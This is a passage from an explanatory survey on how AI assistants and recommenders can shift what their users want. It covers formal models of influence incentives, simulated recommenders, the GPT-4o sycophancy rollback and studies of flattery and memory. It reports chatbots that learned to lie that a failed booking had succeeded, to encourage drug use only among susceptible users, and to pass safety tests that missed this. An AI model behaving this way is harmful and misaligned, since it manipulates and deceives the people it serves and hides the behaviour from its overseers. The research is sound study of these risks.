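Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its pull when the user is badly adapted to their circumstances. On its own, this leaves the record at the old values, and the assistant draws the user back toward them when its pull returns. Raising r at the same time largely prevents this. But the assistant would need to know how far the user is from E, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that a real system could only estimate this from proxies. Their equations also give the assistant perfect readings of the user. If that were true, it could set r to 1 and reduce the user's lag to 0.044. But if the readings were as noisy as Alice's dinners, that setting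 would make the assistant follow the noise.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest assumption is that a best set of values exists and that adapting to it is good. For Alice's diet, a doctor might supply something like E. It is much less clear that there is a correct answer to how much she should value good food over a longer life. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish helpful change from harmful change. If a society were drifting towards contempt for human rights, assistants that held people to their earlier values might protect them.

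The model also leaves out the benefits of having an assistant, such as saved time or better information. When users delegate a task, the assistant acts on its record, which under steady drift is further out of date than the users' own values. So the theorem that the best amount of pull is zero follows almost directly from the assumptions.

The figures for steady drift may be too pessimistic as well. They apply when circumstances keep moving in the same direction, but in the simulations the best values move at random between shocks. Many of these random steps cancel out, so with steps of 0.002, a user without an assistant would typically be only about 0.006 from the best values, compared with 0.04 under steady drift.

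Nobody has measured a, the strength of the pull. Tomašev and colleagues cite the experiments on co-writing, debate and conspiracy theories as evidence that AI influences people, but none of them tested whether an assistant that keeps serving someone's old preferences draws the person back to them. HorizonBench shows that models sometimes act on outdated preferences, which supports the second equation more than the first. A direct test would recruit people who have just been through a major life event, randomly assign each an assistant with either an old or an updated record, and compare what the two groups want some months later.

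The assistant in these equations also can't lead the user towards new values. Its record is an average of values the user has already held, so it can only slow the user down or draw them back. The model can therefore show lock-in but not manipulation, such as when the assistant soothed Alice until she stopped worrying about her health. An extension in which a developer's fixed values also shape the record comes closer, since users then move towards values they may never have held, but those values aren't selected for making people easier to satisfy. The assistant in the model holds Alice back only as a side effect of keeping a record of her past values, whereas a system that plans ahead could do so because its objective rewards it.

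## When does a system gain by changing what people want?

Whether a planning system gains by changing what people want depends on which of their opinions its objective counts and how far ahead it plans. Carroll and colleagues study both with an extension of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts one step at a time. A Markov decision process consists of the world's possible states, the system's possible actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. The system looks for the plan with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. A plan is a rule that picks an action for every situation, so it can respond to surprises.

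The extension, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's state of mind, θ, which includes anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both the world and the person, with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and each state of mind has its own reward function R_θ. The model contains both early and late Alice's scores for a burger, regardless of which Alice is present, so somebody has to decide whose score counts.

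An ordinary process can include Alice's state of mind in the state of the world, but Carroll and colleagues argue that doing so either leaves open which of her states of mind should be used for scoring or makes that choice without saying so. The obvious reading is that each moment should be scored by Alice's state of mind at that moment, but this is only one option, and often a bad one. They also prove that once somebody has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, it always fits into an ordinary process whose state records everything that has happened so far.

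### What counts as an influence incentive

The model includes an option of doing nothing, and the inaction baseline is what happens if the system always takes it. A plan influences the person if it makes any sequence of their states of mind more or less likely than under the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every best plan under it influences the person.

This definition doesn't depend on why the change happens. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting unpredictably, and unpredictable behaviour makes people anxious. The objective creates an influence incentive, even though the anxiety itself doesn't increase the system's reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses a more informal definition, by which an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the system's reward during training. The anxiety would not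 count by that definition. The broader definition seems more useful here, because people may mind being changed whether or not the change increases the system's reward.

Whether a recommender system counts as influencing people depends heavily on what doing nothing means, because the system has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inaction baseline and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The Twitter experiment used the latest tweets from accounts people followed, and other researchers have used random recommendations or no platform at all.

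### Converting Bob

In the main example, a system chooses at each step between showing Bob conspiracy theories and doing nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back, which is unrealistically quick but keeps the sums simple. Bob scores the two actions like this:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

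Original Bob would want the system to leave him alone even if it had already converted him, while converted Bob would want the conspiracy theories even if he had recovered. No plan is best by both sets of scores, so the designer has to choose which scores to use at each step. There are three fairly natural choices. Real-time reward scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, final reward scores every step by his preferences at the end, and initial reward, which is the fixed model, scores every step by his preferences at the start.

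The table gives the total for showing conspiracy theories at every step, then the total for doing nothing at every step. Bob starts out unconverted, and no mixture of the two actions has a higher total than the better of these two plans.

| Objective | Formula | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θ(t) | −100 or 10 | 0 or 20 | 100 or 30 |
| Final reward | Σ R_θ(H) | 100 or 10 | 200 or 20 | 300 or 30 |
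| Initial reward | Σ R_θ(0) | −100 or 10 | −200 or 20 | −300 or 30 |

Under real-time reward, the first conspiracy theory earns −100 points because original Bob hates it, and each later one earns 100 because converted Bob loves it. Over H steps, influencing Bob earns 100H − 200 points, compared with 10H for leaving him alone. Influence is behind after two steps, with 0 points to 20, but ahead from the third step on.

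Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to maximising real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Such a system needs no concept of a preference, because it can treat users' reactions like any other pattern in its data. If some sequences of posts lead to more clicks later, training will tend to favour them.

Hibbard's 2001 detector belongs here too. The detector is fixed, but it measures the happiness of people as they are at the time, so the preferences behind that happiness can still change.

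### Can Bob's scores be added up?

Reward learning does not ensure that 100 points mean the same to original Bob and converted Bob. One possible defense of real-time reward depends on that assumption: that converting Bob is right because, by his scores, he gains more than he loses. If original Bob knew how the system would use his scores, he could change his −100 to −1,000, and the system would not gain from influencing him until the 13th step. Converted Bob could then raise his +100 to +1,000, and the system would again gain from the third step. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end.

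In another of their examples, maximizing real-time reward goes against what both of the person's selves prefer. The person at first gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Influence changes their state of mind, and they then give 25 points for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both selves prefer being left alone by 5 points, but over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

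The system gains here because the changed person scores everything 20 points higher. That may be a real improvement, if the person has become happier in general, but they may only be scoring more generously or expecting less. The scores are the same in all three cases, so a system that maximises them will pursue all three equally, which is the error Hibbard admitted in 2012.

### Letting the final self decide

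Final reward is attractive because people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. But it ignores what the person thought along the way, so even the penalty for converting Bob disappears. Once converted, Bob looks back at his conversion and gives it 100 points, so the system gains from influencing him after a single step.

Carroll and colleagues compare this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater reads a whole answer before judging it, so the answer can change the rater's mind first. Flattery, a confident tone or a convenient omission could all improve the rating. They concede that the comparison is a stretch, because it treats every word as a step that might change the reader's preferences. It also concerns influence on raters, who are usually not the people the chatbot will later serve. Still, it gives a reason to expect a system to flatter people even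 if its designers didn't intend it.

The appendix contains a second story with exactly the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates until she has started, or leave her where she is. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, including the ones she resented. Many people would want the system to side with Bob's original self and leave him alone, but to nudge Diana even though her original self objects. No rule based only on the scores can do both.

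The scores probably leave out something that a better model would include. But to build that model, a designer would need to know in advance what to include for every kind of influence a system might discover, from hobbies to political parties. Deciding which self has authority takes an argument about Bob and Diana that isn't in the mathematics.

### How the fixed model goes wrong

Initial reward serves Bob well in the table, where he starts out unconverted. It also seems to remove the system's incentive to change people's preferences, since it ignores their later ones.

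Suppose, though, that Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. The best plan under this objective is then to lock him in by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. If he recovers, the system will convert him again, because under the scores it learned, showing him another conspiracy theory is worth 200 points more than leaving him alone. His new objections don't change those scores. A more capable planner would be better at locking him in.

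A more ordinary case is a therapy chatbot. The developer learns a reward function from a user, Charlie, when he first signs up and still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Training over long simulated conversations then produces a chatbot that encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a case based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players make soup together. Each soup earns 25 points and takes three onions and one plate. The human player gets an extra θ points of enjoyment from delivering an onion and 1 − θ from delivering a plate. Doing a job makes them enjoy it more, so each onion they deliver moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

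A player who starts out enjoying only plates (θ = 0) gets up to 26 points from each soup, but someone who enjoyed only onions would get up to 28, because every soup takes three onions. A robot that maximises real-time reward can therefore gain by blocking the plates until the player delivers onions instead and comes to enjoy them. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop the player from delivering even a single onion, including when that would help the team, because one onion would move θ to 0.5 and the player might start spending time on a job they didn't originally enjoy.

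### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can also lead a system to change the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet if he became one.

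An assistant that maximises initial reward will encourage Derek to write and then keep encouraging him, because he scored a poet's life highly when he first described his ambition. Once he is living that life, he scores it at −10 per step. The assistant would do the same if he scored it at −1,000, since its objective doesn't include his later scores. Maximising initial reward can therefore lead to outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by the standards the person holds when they occur.

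The assistant gains nothing by making Derek hate poetry, but the situation he originally rated highest also changes his mind. Under some earlier definitions of incentives, which consider only whether a system can raise its reward by controlling something, this would not count as a problem. Under the definition that compares Derek with the inaction baseline, the assistant clearly has an influence incentive.

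In a more contrived example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, and he scores this situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system that maximises initial reward makes him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three units and drinks two. His life now scores a perfect 0 by his original standards, but he scores it at −5 by his new ones, because he still misses his target and is also worried.

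The best plan under final reward is even stranger. The system encourages Derek at every step except the last, then stops. Presumably he goes back to admiring poets from a distance once he stops being one, and his preferences at that point determine the reward for all the poetry.

It isn't obvious that Derek's assistant does wrong under initial reward. He said that he wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and people do make such sacrifices knowingly. Carroll and colleagues mark the outcome as undesirable, but they say that readers may disagree with their labels. What the example does refute is the idea that a fixed model is safe because it gives a system no reason to change anyone. (They also examine several objectives designed to prevent influence, which have drawbacks of their own.)

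### Planning further ahead

Compared with doing nothing, the first conspiracy theory loses the system 110 points and each later one gains it 90, so converting Bob gives a higher total from the third step onward. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward. Their result applies to problems with a finite number of states and no chance events, where the person has two possible states of mind and can never return from the second to the first. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it could ever earn without changing them, then every best plan changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

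The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the same reasoning applies. It is worrying because even a tiny advantage can be enough. If a system lost 110 points by converting someone and then gained only 0.1 per step, it would make up the loss after 1,100 steps. A chatbot that sent someone ten messages a day would reach that point in less than four months.

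The theorem uses an undiscounted sum of rewards, but many real systems give later rewards less weight. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, a gain of 0.1 per step adds up to at most about 10 points, so the system has no reason to give up 110 points for it. At the same discount rate, converting Bob would still produce a net gain from the third step onward.

A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 50 conversations to win someone over to a new political party, a system trained on episodes of ten conversations can never finish the plan, so it can't learn that the plan works. Several researchers have argued for keeping systems short-sighted for this reason.

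Clickbait is the standard counterexample. Suppose a trusting reader gives an ordinary news story 5 points and a clickbait headline 8, but clickbait destroys the reader's trust, after which they give everything 2. (These numbers are made up, but they follow the pattern of the example in Carroll and colleagues.) A system that plans only one step ahead picks the clickbait, and so changes the reader, because it doesn't account for the lower scores that follow. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 12 points, while ordinary news throughout earns 15.

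The best three-step plan is two ordinary stories followed by clickbait, which earns 18 points. Clickbait comes last because no later steps remain for it to harm. This matters for systems that train on conversations or sessions with a fixed end. A system that makes a new three-step plan after every story never shows clickbait, because it carries out only the first step of each plan and clickbait is always the last.

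One reason YouTube explored longer horizons was to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that longer horizons could also let a recommender learn to make viewers addicted, a strategy that takes longer to carry out and to produce results. They report no evidence that YouTube's system did this, and say it is still unclear whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

There may be no safe horizon length in between. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence takes two steps and loses 10 points at each. It then gains 9 points, 8, 7 and so on, like a fad that wears off, while doing nothing gains 1 point per step. Influence is the better plan if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps, and the worse one if it is shorter or longer. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no problem with either and might reasonably, but mistakenly, choose 10.

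It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube picked whichever video had the highest prediction for how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. This looks like planning one step ahead, but the prediction depended on what the recommender would show next. YouTube also retrained the predictor on what viewers did under the latest version, so each round took account of the improvements made in the last. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough and the viewers' environment stays stable, this process converges on the same plan as long-horizon reinforcement learning over the whole session. Noisy predictions and changing audiences probably weaken the effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

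### Why relearning may not free Bob

If initial reward goes wrong because the learned preferences are out of date, the system could learn them again every month. Whether this helps depends on whether the system has itself changed people's preferences in the meantime.

If Bob was a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system has spent the month keeping him that way. When the developer relearns his reward function, he still scores conspiracy theories at +100, so the new model matches the old one and the system continues as before. Relearning corrects a model only if the person has changed since the last time, and the system acts to keep Bob from changing.

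Chance could still free Bob. Suppose that, despite the system's efforts, he has a 5% chance at each step of returning to his original views, and that the system converts him again at the next step. Each monthly round of questions then has a 5% chance of reaching him while he holds his original views. The first round that does will free him, because the system will learn that he wants to be left alone. This takes 20 months on average. If the system had done nothing, he would have recovered in one step.

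Relearning Derek's preferences more often would shorten the wait and help him considerably. A system that relearned them at every step would stop encouraging him as soon as he began to hate being a poet. But if his ambition then returned, the system would encourage him again, and he could spend years repeatedly taking up poetry and quitting.

All of this assumes that the system plans as though its current reward function will last. If it instead takes the monthly updates into account and scores each month by what Bob will say that month, its objective becomes real-time reward with monthly updates. It would then gain by making sure that Bob has easily satisfied preferences at each update.

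## Have trained systems learned to change their users?

A trained system won't necessarily act on an influence incentive. The planner in Bob's example had a complete description of how he would react. A real system has to find, by chance during training, a way of changing people that increases its reward, and the training then has to reinforce that behavior.

It is also easy to think a system has learned to change its users when it hasn't. Suppose Alice's assistant has started praising her takeaway dinners. It may have learned only that she likes praise. The praise may also make her care less about her health, but as a side effect that played no part in the training. Or the training may have favoured praise because Alice gives higher ratings later, once she has stopped worrying about her health. Only in this last case has the assistant learned to change her. One way to check is to ask whether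 it would have learned the same behaviour if nothing it did could change anyone.

### Simulated recommenders

The clearest example comes from a simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users because checking whether preferences have shifted requires knowing users' true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people.

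Each simulated user had a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and engaged more with items close to that direction. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy, so a recommender could shift their tastes by showing them mostly one kind of item.

The system could gain engagement by changing users' tastes, because users with some tastes chose more predictably than others. When offered equal numbers of items worth 1 point and 0 points of engagement, a user whose taste pointed to 80° would pick a 1-point item about 73% of the time, compared with about 98% for a user at 270°. All users started near 130°.

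The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement at the current step, with a long-horizon one, which used reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement. The table gives the average total for each, scored according to three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
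| Tastes users would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement. But it had driven users away from their original tastes and towards one part of the circle, so the items they chose were worth about nothing when judged by those original tastes.

The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly. It got no credit for later engagement, so this was a side effect. The long-horizon recommender shifted users further because training favoured the extra shift for the engagement that followed.

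A company could produce such a recommender from its ordinary records. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues fitted a model of users to 7,500 histories of recommendations and choices, then trained another long-horizon recommender entirely on that model. When tested on the original simulated users, this recommender scored 6.40 judged by their tastes at the time and −1.24 judged by their starting tastes. The fitted model also understated the damage, estimating the first long-horizon recommender's score by starting tastes at 1.28 when the true score was −0.08.

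It is uncertain how far this applies to real recommenders. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive, and they took the rules for how tastes change from an economic theory rather than data on people. But the simulation does show that a standard training method can find the strategy when one exists.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for similar behaviour in language models, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They also used simulated users, played mostly by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same small language model they trained as the chatbot. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less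 likely, and used the updated chatbot in the next round.

The chatbot had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings the researchers designed, though that behaviour did not always involve changing users.

In a therapy setting, a chatbot learned to encourage users who strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, because they gave it good ratings when it supported them. In a political setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme. Each conversation had only one exchange, and the ratings depended on what users already wanted or believed, so the chatbot learned harmful ways to please users as they were.

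Conversations in the other two settings had two exchanges, so the chatbot's first reply could change the user before they rated the second. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try it. In the other setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their knowing. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

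These two settings support the claim that a language model can learn to change what its users believe or decide because this raises its score. They don't show a lasting change in preferences, since the conversations ended after the second exchange. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. When they tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, so they found no sign of the slow strategies that a system with a long horizon might use.

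Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. The training rewarded the models for giving raters false beliefs, which is very different from changing what the raters want.

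### Targeting a few users

Most people in a therapy-like conversation would probably object to a chatbot that encouraged their drug use. In a more realistic version of that setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, and the rest were put off by it. Each conversation included background that hinted at the user's character, such as whether they were easily convinced or made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use among the susceptible 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice. The same targeting appeared when details other than words like "gullible" distinguished the two groups.

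Ordinary safety tests mostly missed this. The researchers tested the trained chatbots for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Chatbots trained only with susceptible users often scored no worse than the original model, and when just 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were indistinguishable from the original's. Such tests use general questions, which don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

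Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the safety tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. Filtering the training conversations with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of travelling, which the filter often failed to flag as harmful.

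Williams and colleagues also had a chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though its feedback training had not included this kind of reasoning. The reasoning also frequently showed a willingness to manipulate people for their supposed benefit, so reading it might have raised suspicions. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

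Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Manipulation that targets only a few people could still be hard to detect this way. If 2% of users were susceptible and a chatbot changed the decisions of half of them but of no one else, the average effect would be one percentage point.

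### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the company's assistant. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained versions of Llama 3 on a combination of that prediction and rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight on the prediction.

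They randomly assigned users to these versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. A moderate weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the larger one.

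The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of such replies rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The goodbyes show that the chatbot had learned when people give hearts, not how to change people so that they give more.

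The training could hardly have taught the chatbot to change its users. The chatbot answered prompts from past conversations, and the reward model scored each reply separately, so no user read the replies during training and nothing rewarded an effect on later conversations. The experiment is therefore evidence that the chatbot learned to please people as they are. The cheerful versions may also have changed users as a side effect, but Han and colleagues didn't measure this. Meta could have tested it by giving all the groups of users the same version afterwards and checking whether they still reacted differently.

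Han and colleagues suggest that future training could reward longer-term measures such as retention and trust. That would remove the limit on what the chatbot can learn, because rewarding it when people return next month reinforces any behavior that brings them back, including behavior that changes them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had trouble with user feedback in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and added instructions to reduce the flattery two days later. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

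The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback and paying too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

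The new version did well on the usual checks, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive user data. This differs from the failure in the simulations, where the chatbot passed the researchers' sycophancy tests. GPT-4o's flattery was so widespread that an ordinary test might well have detected it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models already had a section against sycophancy.

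OpenAI's account supports the idea that rewarding user approval can produce a chatbot that pleases people. It includes no measurements of whether those people changed, and a few days would have been little time to detect a change.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems of model behaviour as grounds for blocking a release and to test for sycophancy beforehand.

### What flattery does to people

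Whether flattery changes people is a separate question, and the best answer comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). To measure how common flattery is, they first gave 11 language models descriptions of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

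They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who had the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after approving replies, compared with 75% after disapproving ones.

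Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of these differences may therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic. Making the tone friendlier or colder did not significantly change how right people felt, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as objective.

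In these experiments, the change in people was a side effect. The researchers set up the chatbots to approve or disapprove, so training had not selected the approval for its effect on people. The results still give developers reason to worry, because the replies that made people less willing to apologise also got better ratings. Training on those ratings would favour such replies and so change users, but it would favour them just as much if people enjoyed the approval and it had no lasting effect on them.

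A chatbot would learn to change people only if the change itself increased its reward. The three-week study in which flattery made human company less appealing suggests one way this could happen, since people who enjoy their friends less may spend more time with the chatbot. In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found that people who felt sadder when conversations ended were more likely to want AI companionship in future, especially if they had used a friendlier chatbot. A system trained to bring people back could therefore be rewarded for making them sad to leave. But Kirk and colleagues set the chatbots' friendliness themselves, so their trial also shows a side effect rather than a system that learned to change people.

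Their participants also came to rely on the chatbots more when they talked about their feelings. On a 100-point scale, those assigned to emotional topics reported 7.2 points more reliance than those assigned to politics after one week, and 10.1 points more after four. They ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their emotional health was no worse than that of people who had used a chatbot only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

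Not all of this should be called addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concludes that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence falls short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Some dependence may also come from deliberate design rather than from anything the chatbot learned. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* notes that developers program some companion chatbots to seem needy, so that users feel obliged to check on them every day.

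More extreme cases involve delusions. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue for longer when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusion. If a company rewarded its chatbot for long conversations, the chatbot could learn to endorse delusions. The correlation doesn't establish that this would happen, though, because people deeply absorbed in a delusion may talk for longer and prompt more endorsement.

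### Assistants that remember

Many assistants now store notes about their users from one conversation to the next. These notes make the assistants more useful, but can also lead them to agree with opinions the user expressed earlier. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which stored information about a user's beliefs or identity biases the reply towards those beliefs or that identity when the question calls for a neutral, factual answer. If Alice once said that skipping breakfast is healthy, her assistant might repeat this a month later when she asks what the research shows.

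The evidence suggests that how an assistant remembers past conversations affects how much it agrees with the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five language models with three memory systems on artificial conversations in which a user had expressed a misconception. The models agreed with the misconception more when they used a memory system than when they reread the earlier conversations. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the conversation. Perhaps the notes include the user's belief but leave out the assistant's correction.

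*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored user profiles to more agreement with users in several models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building the profiles. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

These tests measured what the assistants wrote, so they show assistants adapting to users as they are. An assistant that keeps repeating Alice's old opinions could also keep her from changing them, as in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, but the tests didn't follow any real person. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that could draw on earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the version without it. Yet memory had no significant effect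 on most outcomes, including emotional health. It moved people about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, whereas a friendlier manner moved them by 14.

That result is reassuring about memory alone, in a chatbot whose training did not reward it for exploiting what it remembered. The simulated chatbot that singled out 2% of its users had only a short description of each person. An assistant trained on Alice's ratings could have months of notes about what worries her and calms her down, and a safety test that began with an empty memory would not show how it treats her.

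## Does retraining settle down when the model has changed the people?

When a company retrains its assistant, the new data comes from people the previous version has already influenced. The assistant and its users could keep changing each other indefinitely, or the process could settle, so that retraining no longer changes the model. Researchers have found fairly broad conditions under which it settles, but it can settle with people in a state they would not have chosen.

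### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecast that a road will be clear tends to turn out wrong, because drivers who see it crowd onto that road.

Developers normally treat their data as coming from a fixed source and look for the model with the lowest loss, or average error, on those data. Here the data depend on which model is in use. L(θ, φ) is the loss of model θ on the data people produce while model φ is in use. Repeated retraining fits each version to the data produced under the previous one, so if θ(t) is version t, version t + 1 is the θ that minimises L(θ, θ(t)).

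A model S is a stable point if θ = S minimises L(θ, S), so retraining on the data produced under S gives S again. A model is an optimal point if it minimises L(θ, θ), which means no other model would have a lower loss once people had responded to it.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a developer only has to retrain on the current data and see whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how people would respond to every alternative model.

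### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the prediction. The same mathematics could describe Alice. Let x be +1 on evenings when she works late and −1 on other evenings. Her assistant predicts that she will want a takeaway with probability 1/2 + θx. It learns only the slope θ.

Left alone, Alice wants a takeaway with probability 1/2 + 0.2x, which is 70% on late evenings and 30% on others. The assistant influences her, perhaps by opening a menu when it expects her to want one, and the true probability becomes 1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)x. The average squared error of its predictions is then

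L(θ, θ) = [1/4 − (0.2 + 0.2θ)²] + (0.2 + 0.2θ − θ)²

The first part is the variance of Alice's choices, which measures how unpredictable she is. The second part measures how far the assistant's probability is from the true one.

| Model | Slope | Predicted chance, late evenings | True chance, late evenings | Variance | Misfit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
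| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

Retraining reaches the stable point quickly. The slope goes from 0.2 to 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and each round removes four fifths of the remaining gap. The loss falls by 0.0065 in total, but only a quarter of this comes from better predictions, and the rest comes from Alice becoming easier to predict.

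Similarly, deploying the assistant immediately reduced the first model's loss from 0.21 on the pre-deployment data to 0.194, even though the assistant's probabilities had been exactly right before deployment and were now wrong.

The optimal model goes further and exaggerates, predicting a takeaway on 83.3% of late evenings when the true figure is 76.7%. The exaggeration is optimal because it makes Alice's habits more regular, which reduces the loss by more than the inaccuracy adds.

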